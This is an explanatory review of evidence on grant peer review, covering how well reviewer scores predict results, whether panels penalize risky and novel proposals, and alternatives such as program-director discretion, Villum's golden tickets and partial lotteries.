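Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found that discussion moved about one in ten applications across a hypothetical funding line, more often downward than upward. In two experiments on real submissions for research awards, Lane and colleagues (2022) showed reviewers the scores that others had given. According to Wang, negative information from one reviewer carried disproportionate weight in the group's evaluation.

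Two other studies had similar results. Jerrim and de Vries, quoted by Carson and colleagues, analysed social science funding in the UK and found that one negative review cut a proposal's chance of success from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviews were very good. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers who read about a weak method or a risky investigator also rated the proposal lower for significance and innovation, even though the descriptions of both were unchanged.

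This could happen to B. If the two admirers hear the objection and move from 1 to 3, B's average worsens from 3.3 to 4.7. That is a useful correction if the detector doesn't work, but otherwise the discussion has spread one reviewer's mistake to the other two. This evidence somewhat weakens the case against the NSF's move away from panel discussion, since discussion does not make scores more reproducible and worsens more scores than it improves. Discussion can still bring out the reason for an 8, which a program officer can use even if the final score is no more reliable.

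### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers' average scores could still be useful if they predict which projects will do well. Li and Agha (2015), annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, tested this on 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with a percentile score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents building on the research. Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same study section in the same year and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution, so reviewers were apparently judging more than the applicant's résumé. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored grants.

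Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, percentiles explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better percentile than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

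Lauer and colleagues (2015) got a similar result using 6,873 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Wang gives a corresponding figure of 52% for how well percentiles could be used to identify the grants that led to a paper in the top tenth by citations.

The 15% and the 1% are roughly consistent. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen percent of 291 is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of that standard deviation. Squaring the ratio gives the share of the variation that percentiles explain, about 0.6%, which is close to what Fang and colleagues found. An agency that makes thousands of awards gains a good deal from 15% more citations, but the same relationship barely helps it choose between A and B.

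*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers another reading, in which reviewers can identify the top 2% of applications but can't rank those between 2% and 20%, where funders usually set the cutoff. Fang and colleagues found that only grants at the 2nd percentile or better clearly outperformed those below them. But they compared individual percentiles, and this test could miss a gradual decline from the 3rd to the 20th. They propose that reviewers identify the top fifth and the agency then choose among them by its own priorities or by a partial lottery.

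### What studies of funded grants leave out

Li and Agha, Fang and colleagues, and Lauer and colleagues all studied only grants that the NIH had funded. A panel that reliably screens out hopeless applications may appear to have little skill when judged only on the applications it let through. Similarly, height explains little of the difference in how well professional basketball players play, because nearly all of them are tall, even though height has a lot to do with who becomes a professional.

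Low-scoring grants that were funded may have unusual strengths, as at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. In Li and Agha's data, about 1% of grants had a percentile worse than 50, and among these, worse scores went with more citations. Such exceptions make scores look less predictive than they are. As Wang explains, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) concluded that correlating scores with citations among funded grants does not validly test whether reviewers can predict success. Funders also often renegotiate a project after review, so the funded work may differ from what the reviewers scored.

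Adding the rejected applicants' later work to the data creates a different problem, since funded scientists may publish more simply because grants pay for their staff and equipment. Li and Agha left out rejected applications for this reason.

A fairer test is the kind Volkow described, in which extra money pays for applications that would normally go unfunded. Danthi and colleagues (2015) published figures from such a test at the heart institute. Stimulus money allowed the institute to fund 165 applications that had missed its payline, along with 458 that had met it. Wang reports no detectable difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. This suggests that the payline was not separating good projects from bad ones, but it does not show that the two groups were equally good.

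Proposals like B are especially likely to be missing from studies of funded grants. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 successful applications out of 2,063 and found that reviewer disagreement did not predict citations, while the average score did. One very bad score usually pulls an application's average below the funding cutoff. The divided applications that still won funding must have had strong support from the other reviewers, so they are weak evidence about the ones that lost.

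### Whether disagreement is worth funding

Reviewers often disagree about rejected proposals. In four sections of a Swiss National Science Foundation call, according to Wang, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding boundary. Some disagreement may reflect risk. When Gallo and Schmaling (2022) asked 605 experienced reviewers to score mock review statements, scores varied more for the statements that described more risk. But disagreement does not seem to be a sign of novelty, since Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found similar levels of it for more and less novel papers across 49 journals.

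To test whether a lone supporter knows something the other reviewers don't, Wang used data from a machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of rejected papers. Rejected papers can usually be published elsewhere, so their later citations can be counted, unlike the results of an unfunded project. Wang ranked 10,625 rejected submissions by different rules and compared the citations of the papers each rule would have accepted. The papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers chosen at random.

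This is evidence that a lone supporter's enthusiasm is mostly noise, at least in judging finished papers. Grant reviewers have to guess whether work will succeed, so their disagreement may mean something different. B also has two supporters and one critic. Wang's ranking by variance, which picks up both kinds of division, beat the ranking by lone enthusiasm but did not clearly beat chance.

Carson and colleagues asked scientists how they would treat reviewer disagreement when choosing projects to fund. In their main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants each ranked sets of four projects for funding. They saw real titles and abstracts with 30 invented reviewer scores, along with the average and standard deviation. The researchers cared most about the average, but they would accept one that was 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance. This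 preference for higher variance was stronger among those whose own work was closer to the project. After accounting for variance, the researchers showed no added preference for scores that clustered at two extremes.

Carson's participants also gave bad and good scores roughly equal weight, unlike the reviewers in Lane and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Carson's participants made their choices alone, with all the scores in front of them.

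Carson and colleagues asked another 250 researchers to choose four projects out of ten, then told them the budget would cover only three. The researchers tended to drop a project with widely spread scores. When they could add a fifth project instead, they showed no preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about.

Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of project scores, including those from Pier and colleagues' simulation. On average, about 10% of the funded projects would change if the funder used the preferences of researchers close to the subject, and about 5% if it used those of the whole group. These percentages do not measure whether the new choices would lead to better research. Only about 9% of the scientists the team contacted completed the experiments, and showing participants the standard deviation may have encouraged them to use it.

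At their exchange rate, B would beat A. B's scores have a variance of 10.9, which is worth about 1.1 points, so its average of 3.3 would count as 2.2 against A's 3.0. But the participants saw 30 scores per project, and with that many, a high variance means that the reviewers are divided. With three scores, one careless reading can produce the same variance, so a funder that rewarded variance automatically would often be rewarding noise. Carson and colleagues also mention using variance only to break ties between proposals with the same average. That rule would not help B, because its average is worse than A's. B's best chance is that a program officer reads the critique behind the 8 and checks whether the objection holds.

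## Whether review penalizes risky and novel proposals

The critic who gave the engineer's scanner an 8 may be right that it will probably fail, but that alone is no reason to reject it. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of success and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. Its expected value (the value of success multiplied by its probability) is 8. A risky project that has a 10% chance of success and would be worth 100 has an expected value of 10. If the two cost the same, a funder that wants the most science for its money should choose the risky one.

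A funder with many such projects can also expect some of them to work. If 20 risky projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On average two succeed, so the 20 projects are worth an average of 200, compared with 160 for 20 safe ones. But about 39% of the time, at most one risky project succeeds, and the funder ends up with less than the safe portfolio's average. With 200 projects of each type, the chance of doing worse than the safe average falls to about 14%.

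A large agency can therefore afford to fund projects that will probably fail, but applicants and reviewers have more at stake in each one. The applicant has a 90% chance of spending years on something that fails, and a reviewer who champions the proposal has a 90% chance of looking wrong. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe research on chemistry in which scientists who tested unexplored relationships had more major successes and more failures. The rewards were too small to make up for the extra failures, so a scientist who cared about her career would have done better to choose safer projects.

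Franzoni and Veugelers also point out that reviewers who have to express a project's impact in a single score will tend to mark down an unlikely breakthrough, which then looks no better than a small but nearly certain gain. They warn that the portfolio argument works only if the projects succeed or fail largely independently, which is hard to judge across fields. If all 20 projects were scanners built on the same untested principle, the chance of at least one success would be 10% instead of 88%.

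### Grant renewals at the NIH

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) tests whether reviewers penalize risk by looking at which grants the NIH renewed. Ideally, the study would have used every application along with its scores and results, but it had data only on funded grants. It covers 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, each running from one competitive review to the next. All were for R01 grants or close equivalents, the NIH's standard support for scientists who run their own laboratories. The NIH renewed the grant in 45.2% of these cycles.

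Projects can fail in different ways, so no single measure captures their risk. In the late 1970s, few scientists doubted that genetically altered bacteria could make insulin, but the laboratory work was hard and rival teams were close behind. Early cancer immunotherapy had fewer competitors, but nobody knew whether a treatment could attack tumors and spare healthy tissue. Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures of risk, all based on the papers a grant produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants on each measure with the safest tenth, adjusting for the investigator's age, gender, citations and earlier funding, and for the institution, study section and year.

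| Measure | What makes a grant risky | Gap in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Its papers include both highly cited and barely cited ones | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Disruption | Later papers cite its work but ignore the sources it drew on | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | Its papers combine subject terms in ways new to the investigator | 6.9 | 15.2% |
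| Standing out | Its papers combine terms in ways absent from other grants in the same study section and institute | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The gap appeared across the NIH's institutes, stayed fairly stable over the years, and did not shrink when a grant came up for its second or third renewal.

The gap in renewal rates is largest for disruption, but most of it comes from the least disruptive grants. The NIH renewed the least disruptive tenth 8.9 points more often than grants in the middle of the range, and the most disruptive tenth only 2.2 points less often. The most disruptive grants of all were renewed more often than those just below them. On this measure, reviewers seem to favor work that builds on existing findings more than they penalize work that overturns them. For extreme outcomes, the gap splits almost evenly, with 5.1 points at the safe end and 4.4 at the risky end.

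Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk, as the share of term pairs in a grant's papers that had first appeared together in PubMed within the previous three years. The NIH renewed more novel grants more often, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Controlling for novelty did little to reduce that penalty. Using novelty as a proxy for risk in these data would therefore wrongly suggest that NIH reviewers favor risk.

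It is less clear how much of the renewal gap reviewers cause. The study is observational, and Azoulay and Greenblatt claim only an association. Some grants ended because the investigator never applied for a renewal, and Azoulay (2023) concedes in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* that public data cannot separate these cases from refusals. The problem is probably worst for pivoting, since a scientist who has changed subjects has an obvious reason to seek a new grant instead of extending the old one.

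Azoulay and Greenblatt reply that most investigators do seem to apply for renewal. In 2015 the NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications and renewed a similar share, 35.9%, of the grants in their sample. They add that if risk-takers don't apply because they expect a refusal, the effect on science is much the same as if they had been refused. Both points are fair, but the 2015 comparison covers all grants together, so it can't show whether risk-takers applied as often as everyone else.

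The measures are also indirect, since none of them records a project's chance of failing, and a barely cited paper can come from careless work as easily as from a bold idea. Azoulay said in 2023 that his team had not yet checked the measures against outside evidence, such as experts' judgments of risk. The team also had to assume that investigators who took risks in one cycle would propose similar risks for the next.

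Other flaws in the data would make the penalty look too small. The data leave out projects that failed so badly that they produced no papers, as well as risky applications that the NIH turned down. Azoulay and Greenblatt ran a standard check for missing variables, which suggested that unmeasured differences between grants would have to matter more than the measured ones to erase the gap. The best reason to believe in the penalty is that four measures with different weaknesses all give results in the same direction.

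The estimated gaps shrank a little between versions, from 7.7 points for pivoting and 6.1 for standing out in Azoulay's 2023 paper to 6.9 and 4.0 in February 2025. In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt keep the four measures and the main finding but give no percentages. They now define risk as a scientist's choice, made beforehand, to commit to a project whose outcomes are more spread out or less well understood than those of the alternatives. Extreme outcomes and disruption fit this definition poorly because both depend on how the work turned out.

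### Novel applicants and novel proposals

Most other studies deal with novelty, and several measure it in the applicant's past work instead of the proposal. The European Union founded the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examined about 8,700 applications to the ERC from 2007 to 2013.

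Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) did not have the text of the proposals, so they looked for highly novel papers among each applicant's publications from the previous five years. A paper qualified if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and if the pairing was unusual enough to put it in the top 1% of its field. They treated such papers as a sign of risk-taking because earlier research had found them especially likely to end up either highly cited or hardly cited at all. The study's journal title, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, is more accurate than its earlier one because the study measured novelty and only inferred risk-taking from it.

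Overall, the ERC funded applicants with a highly novel paper about as often as other applicants. The penalty for novelty appeared when the team adjusted for the number of papers each applicant had published, along with field, country and other factors. Prolific scientists have more chances to produce a novel paper, so the raw comparison understates the penalty.

By the team's estimates, if an applicant with neither a highly novel nor a highly cited paper had a 10% chance of funding, a similar applicant with a highly novel paper would have had about a 7% chance, one with a highly cited paper about 20%, and one with both about 15%. Novelty was therefore associated with a lower chance of funding even among applicants with highly cited work.

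The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, although Franzoni and Veugelers report that those at top institutions were not penalized. Early-career applicants who reached the second round and were rejected went on to produce less novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these scientists had learned that risk is not rewarded. If so, one funder's penalty also means that other funders receive fewer novel proposals.

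Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the study captures only one aspect of novelty. She thinks many of the applicants it counts as novel are working across two or more fields, and she conceded that such proposals have a slightly lower chance of funding. Most ERC panels cover a single discipline, so their members may have misjudged these proposals without being averse to risk. But Leptin also said the ERC had dropped feasibility from its first-round criteria because the criterion worked against high-risk projects, so the council evidently thought caution was part of the problem.

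Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, found a larger penalty at SINERGIA, a Swiss program for collaborative breakthrough research. Among 255 applications from 2008 to 2012, those led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were about 31 percentage points less likely to win an award, after adjustments for the team's record and the project's size and subject. These estimates rest on few cases. The paper's percentages imply that novel scientists led only about 35 applications and won about 10 of them (29%), compared with 47% for other applicants.

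The Swiss study is also weak evidence about risk. Ayoubi and colleagues counted scientists as novel only if later papers reused one of their new combinations of journals at least 20 times within five years, which leaves out novel ideas that few or no later papers took up. The penalty does not seem to have deterred novel scientists from applying, since they were about 15% more likely to apply than other Swiss scientists with similar records.

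Feliciani and colleagues (2026), whose work Franzoni and Veugelers summarize, measured the novelty of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation rather than of applicants' past papers, since a scientist known for unusual papers may still submit a conventional proposal. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meetings, however, a novel proposal was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than a conventional one with the same average score, in competitions where about 21% won. Panels may therefore add a penalty that the written reviews don't show. They can't be the only cause, because the medical school's reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment worked alone and still marked down the most novel proposals.

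Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) studied novelty at the NIH by estimating the age of the ideas in biomedical papers. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the study found that the NIH had become less inclined over several decades to fund work on the newest ideas. The agency favored ideas 7 to 10 years old over older and newer ones.

This is hard to reconcile with Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding that the NIH rewarded novelty, which they measured by term pairs no more than three years old. One possible explanation is that an investigator with a new idea has to persuade the first panel with little evidence, whereas one seeking a renewal can point to papers in which the idea has already worked. Azoulay and Greenblatt also suggest that funders may like "safe" novelty, meaning projects that look innovative but are unlikely to fail.

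Of these studies, only Azoulay and Greenblatt's separates risk from novelty. The others show that several funders put novel proposals or scientists who do novel work at a disadvantage. They don't show that reviewers would object to a familiar kind of project with poor odds, such as a fifth drug of a type that has failed four times.

### Whether some penalty is justified

Reviewers may be right to penalize risk. The risky project in the opening example beats the safe one only if its chance of success is above 8%, and scientists may be too optimistic about their own ideas. If the applicant claims a 10% chance but the true chance is 5%, the project has an expected value of 5, and the reviewer is right to discount the claim. Great discoveries also do not always require taking large risks. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of the Human Genome Project, which was very likely to succeed and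 which people expected to be very valuable.

Public funders also answer to legislators, who may prefer steady results to frequent failures and an occasional major success. A portfolio of 20 risky projects would produce nothing about one time in eight. An agency that lost its budget after such a round could not fund the next one, however good its average would have been. Individual reviewers feel a similar pressure. Leptin cites the view of some ERC panel members that, with so much money in one grant, "we cannot afford that this would fail".

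Funders also have to give scientists a reason to work hard, but they can't easily observe effort. When a project fails, it is hard to tell whether the idea was a long shot or the scientist was idle. Renewing grants regardless of results would reward idleness as well as risk-taking, so funders have reason to reward visible success.

But this pushes scientists toward safe projects. If any success earns a renewal, a scientist who works hard has an 80% chance of renewal with the safe project and only a 10% chance with the risky one. To make the two equally attractive, success on the risky project would have to bring the scientist eight times the reward. Funders may therefore have to discourage some risk to get scientists to put in the effort. This defense works best for renewals, where the funder judges results. It gives reviewers less reason to mark down a risky plan before the work has begun.

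Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty for risk may be justified, but they looked for signs that the NIH's is too large. They reasoned that a funder should be most open to risk when it knows least about a project's potential value, as with new investigators and novel subjects. But on most measures the penalty was larger for these two groups, and it was smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. Some of these differences are imprecisely estimated, and for novel subjects the penalty was clearly larger only on the measures of pivoting and standing out. The larger penalty for new investigators might also be justified, because reviewers may have more reason to suspect overoptimism in someone without a track record.

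They also compared the grants that the NIH renewed. If reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky ones that pass should turn out better than the safe ones. Patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often on all four measures, but for extreme outcomes the pattern reversed after an adjustment for the grant's earlier productivity.

This is suggestive, but risky grants may vary more in quality, in which case those that win renewal would be better on average even if reviewers held all grants to the same standard. A stronger test would compare risky and safe grants that only just won renewal.

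## Selection rules designed for high-risk research

A funder that thinks its panels are too cautious can urge reviewers to be bolder or change how it turns their reviews into awards. Some funders let one employee choose which proposals to fund. Others give each reviewer a vote that overrides the rest of the panel, or draw lots among the proposals that pass review. A few fund a scientist for many years instead of funding a project.

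### Program directors who decide

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), in the United States Department of Energy, funds energy technology that is too uncertain for industry to develop alone. It took its methods from DARPA, the military's advanced research agency. ARPA-E hires technical experts as program directors for three-year terms, and each director designs a program around a technical target. One early program sought electric car batteries that cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the typical cost was $800 to $1,200.

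Applicants to ARPA-E first submit a short concept paper. After outside experts review it, the agency encourages some applicants to write a full proposal. Another group of outside experts scores the full proposals from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management, and applicants can reply briefly to the reviewers' comments. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agrees.

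A program director can go beyond a ranking by reading the reason for a bad score and the applicant's answer to it, and by choosing projects that complement each other. The battery program funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium, so that one failed idea would not make all the projects fail. Individual reviewers see only a few proposals and can't judge what each would add to the whole. Program directors also leave after a few years, so they have little career reason to build a record of safe choices. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, found that the agency's culture of openness and empowerment encourages risk-taking.

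In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined how program directors used this freedom, using 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. For each program, they identified which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number in order of average score. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded under that rule. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69%, so they paid some attention to the reviews but often overruled them.

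The directors tended to overrule reviewers in favor of proposals that divided them. Among proposals to the same program with the same average score, those whose scores had a standard deviation one point higher had a 14-percentage-point higher chance of selection. This result is not statistically significant when proposals with fewer than three reviews are excluded. There is stronger evidence that the directors followed the most favorable reviewer. Each extra point on a proposal's highest score raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made no detectable difference. In the British social science data that Carson and colleagues quote, by contrast, a single negative review cut a proposal's chances by more than half.

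Directors also seemed to favor proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. But Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, and only 2% of reviews used "creative", so the result may be a fluke.

Low-scoring projects did about as well as high-scoring ones at producing publications, patent applications, and signs of commercial interest such as private investment. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the directors' choices involved no significant tradeoff in short-term performance, but the small sample weakens that conclusion. Projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Only 45% of all the projects produced one, so the data can't rule out a substantially lower publication rate for low-scoring projects. In one of the few comparisons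 that did show a difference, projects with an especially hostile reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

Goldstein and Kearney also had no results for the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, so they could not tell what the agency gave up by rejecting them. Their data end about six years after the first projects began, and they note that new energy technology takes decades to have its full effect. (Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.) The study is good evidence that program directors will support divisive proposals when an agency lets them, but much weaker evidence about whether those proposals are worth supporting.

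One danger of letting program directors choose projects is that no one else's judgment offsets their mistakes. In interviews, some ARPA-E directors said they wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, while others preferred high risk throughout, so an applicant's chances may depend on who runs the program. ARPA-E gives a proposal to another director when the usual one has a conflict of interest, but this doesn't correct for blind spots or pet interests. Directors may also find it easier to choose when they have a specific target, such as a price for batteries, than when the aim is good science. Goldstein and Kearney warn that the method may not suit agencies without a comparable mission.

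The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also relies on program directors, but asks them to defend their choices. ARIA (2024) sets out the process in two stages:

1. Applicants send a concept paper of up to three pages. The program director and at least one outside reviewer assess it, and the director recommends whether to encourage a full proposal. ARIA's chief executive approves these recommendations.
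2. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, assess each full proposal. They all meet to discuss it, and the director may put questions to the applicant. The director then presents a portfolio to an internal meeting, which checks that the selection is fair and fits the program's goals. The chief executive gives final approval.

ARIA's reviewers score each criterion and the proposal as a whole, but the overall score is not a sum or an average. ARIA expects proposals to be very strong on some criteria and weak on others, and averaging would lower their scores. Expert reviewers cannot advance or reject a proposal, so the rules would let a director recommend one even after three hostile reviews.

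The internal meeting may catch favoritism, but it could also bring back some of the caution that ARIA wants to avoid, since a director who has to justify a choice to colleagues may prefer one that is easy to justify. The written rules don't show how often directors overrule their reviewers. ARIA could find out by repeating Goldstein and Kearney's comparison, since it already collects overall scores. It would learn more if it also followed the high-scoring proposals that its directors reject.

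### Golden tickets

A funder can give this kind of power to its reviewers as well as to employees such as program directors. Denmark's Villum Foundation, a private funder of science and engineering, has done so since 2017 in its Villum Experiment program. The program is for ideas that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. The foundation worries that panels that decide by consensus may reject such ideas as unripe or even naive.

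Reviewers for the Villum Experiment programme receive proposals without the applicants' names or CVs. According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel rate each application independently. Each member also has one decisive vote, or golden ticket, for an application they find especially promising. The foundation ranks the applications by score, taking the golden tickets into account. Staff and advisers then check the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants and disqualify anyone without the necessary expertise, and the board makes the awards. The foundation tries to fund every application with a golden ticket and has said that its board needs strong arguments to refuse one.

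The program attracts so many applicants that Villum Foundation now limits how much its reviewers read. According to its page for applicants, it received 1,207 short expressions of interest in 2025 and drew 350 by lot before anyone had reviewed them. If all 350 led to eligible proposals, each panel member would have read about 50 and could have singled out one.

The ticket lets a lone supporter act on something she may know that averaging the scores would hide, but a reviewer's favorite is also partly a product of luck. Suppose a reviewer scores 50 equally good proposals, and the noise in her scores has a standard deviation of one point. On average, her favorite will score about 2.2 points above its true quality, because it is the proposal with the largest of 50 random errors. If the other two reviewers are unimpressed, they may have missed its merits or may just not share her error.

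Tickets have certainly affected the awards. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that reviewers used them to choose 31% of the grants in one round. Tickets probably changed the outcome for fewer grants than that, since reviewers may use them on proposals that would have won anyway.

There is much less evidence on how these projects turn out. According to Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2026) used interviews and surveys to study how the program's grantees perceive risk. *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023) reports that grantees spontaneously described research under the program's conditions as fun and work on mainstream grants as less so. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* discloses that the foundation paid for a study at the university. Grantees' accounts can't show whether a lone supporter picks better projects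 than a panel does, although happy grantees may well do better work.

*Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) notes that the program's reviewers don't know who the applicants are and don't deliberate. Either feature might help unusual ideas without any tickets, so even good results would be hard to attribute to the ticket.

### A test on conference papers

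Wang's September 2026 preprint on rejected machine-learning papers indirectly tests golden tickets. Wang supposed that the International Conference on Learning Representations had accepted 10% more papers each year, drawn from a pool of 10,625 rejected papers. Papers chosen by average score had the lead of 7.75 citation percentiles mentioned earlier over those chosen for having one unusually strong supporter, with a margin of error from 4.35 to 11.09.

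Wang measured strong support as the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, after removing the part that its average score could predict. Papers chosen by this measure ranked 1.1 percentile points below papers drawn at random, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In a second test, Wang paired papers that had the same average score, year and number of reviewers. One paper in each pair had at least one score above the estimated bar for acceptance, and the other had none. Across 698 pairs, the difference in citations was only 0.17 percentile points, so a single favorable score had no detectable value for predicting citations once the average was known.

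The result counts against the simplest argument for golden tickets, that a lone high score is valuable information in itself. It is weaker evidence about how real tickets would perform. Because Wang's measure removes the effect of the average, it can pick papers that all but one reviewer thought poor. A reviewer with a real ticket would probably use it on the proposal she scored highest. When Wang ranked papers by their highest score alone, without the adjustment, the selected papers beat a random draw by 5.6 points, compared with 6.6 points when ranked by average score. Tickets used this way might therefore work nearly as well as the average score, though they would not improve on it.

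Real tickets are also scarce, so their holders have to choose which proposals to use them on. A conference reviewer can give a high score to every paper they like, so a score carries less information than the choice of one proposal in 50. Wang could not track reviewers across papers, and so could not simulate this scarcity or correct for generous reviewers.

Another limitation is that Wang compared average citations over two years, while supporters of golden tickets hope for a few extraordinary successes. A rule could do no better than chance on average and still find more of these. Wang could not trace citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers, and a supporter of tickets could argue that these include some of the exceptional papers that reviewers overlooked. The study also used finished papers, whereas grant reviewers judge plans. It is a single-author preprint, although its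 public data and code partly make up for that. A funder should treat it as a reason to test golden tickets before relying on them.

The NSF may soon do that. In its 2027 budget request, it proposed an office for metascience, the scientific study of research itself, and mentioned golden tickets among the methods the office could explore, according to the American Institute of Physics. Wang describes the proposal as a plan for trials across the whole foundation. When NSF announced the office in September 2026, it promised to expand what works and drop the rest.

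The same request, however, would reduce the number of competitive awards from an estimated 7,400 in 2025 to 2,900 in 2027. NSF expects this to lower the share of proposals it funds from 19% to 8%. With so few awards, each ticket would be more likely to displace a proposal that the whole panel rated highly. NSF could learn whether the tickets are worth that displacement by dividing a set of extra awards among proposals chosen by ticket holders, those with the next-best average scores, and those drawn at random, and comparing the results.

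### Partial lotteries

Random draws are also useful outside experiments. If reviewers can't tell which of two good proposals is better, a strict ranking makes an arbitrary choice look like a judgment, while a partial lottery is openly arbitrary. A lottery may also spare panels from arguing over tiny differences, and it keeps reviewers' preferences for familiar topics or famous names from deciding the last few awards.

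Heyard and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed scores from the Swiss National Science Foundation and found, according to Wang, that the ranking near the funding line was too uncertain to justify a sharp cutoff. They propose funding the proposals clearly above the line, rejecting those clearly below it, and drawing lots among the rest.

In a simplified calculation, the uncertain band is wide when a proposal has only three reviewers. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the noise in the average of three scores has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58 points. A funder with a cutoff of 3.0 might call a proposal uncertain if its average is within two standard deviations of the cutoff. The band would then run from about 1.8 to 4.2 on the NIH's nine-point scale, and both the consistently liked proposal A and the divisive scanner proposal B would enter the draw. With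 12 reviewers, the band would run from about 2.4 to 3.6. If the funder demanded less certainty and used one standard deviation, the band would be half as wide.

*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels used random selection for only 8 of 134 applications. Some panel members had reservations about it, but acceptance grew over time.

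Other funders set a minimum standard and choose at random from every proposal that meets it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among them. This method is simpler because the funder doesn't need to estimate the uncertainty in each score. But if 100 proposals pass and the funder can afford 25, the best one has a 75% chance of losing, perhaps to a proposal that barely passed, even if every reviewer loved it. The paper argues that a funder should never support a weaker proposal while turning down one that is clearly stronger. A lottery limited to the uncertain band largely avoids this, provided the funder has estimated the uncertainty well.

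The New Zealand council uses its lottery for Explorer Grants, a scheme for unconventional ideas. Wang reports that applicants favored random selection by about two to one in a survey by Liu and colleagues (2020). This result is useful to a funder worried about complaints, although people who dislike lotteries may not have applied. Wang also cites research in which scientists rejected purely random funding but accepted a lottery among proposals that peer reviewers had already screened. Neither study measured whether lotteries led to better research.

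Germany's Volkswagen Foundation ran a more informative trial in its Experiment! program. According to *To fund or not to fund?*, a jury read anonymous proposals and rejected those that weren't good enough. The jury then picked its favorites for funding, and the remaining proposals entered a lottery supervised by the foundation's legal officer. The foundation could therefore compare the jury's favorites with proposals the jury had found good but less convincing.

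*Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports no difference between the two groups in publications or patent applications. If the jury had been good at picking the best of the acceptable proposals, its favorites should have done better. This is some of the best evidence for partial lotteries, because the foundation funded both groups and had screened both for quality. The comparison can't show that the jury's first screening was unnecessary, since the rejected proposals never entered the draw. Publication counts also don't measure whether either group produced more breakthroughs. The program also gave more awards to women and early-career researchers, and both the anonymous review and the lottery may have contributed to this.

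The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program, which began in 2019, comes closer to testing whether such rules bring in riskier research. The fund's scientific board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury decides which are fundable, and a partly random draw helps decide the awards. Grants of €50,000 to €175,000 last up to two years. The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the program together with the fund. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that citations to the funded work varied significantly more than in the fund's conventional programs. About a quarter of grantees said they had not achieved their original aims, but most had no trouble publishing.

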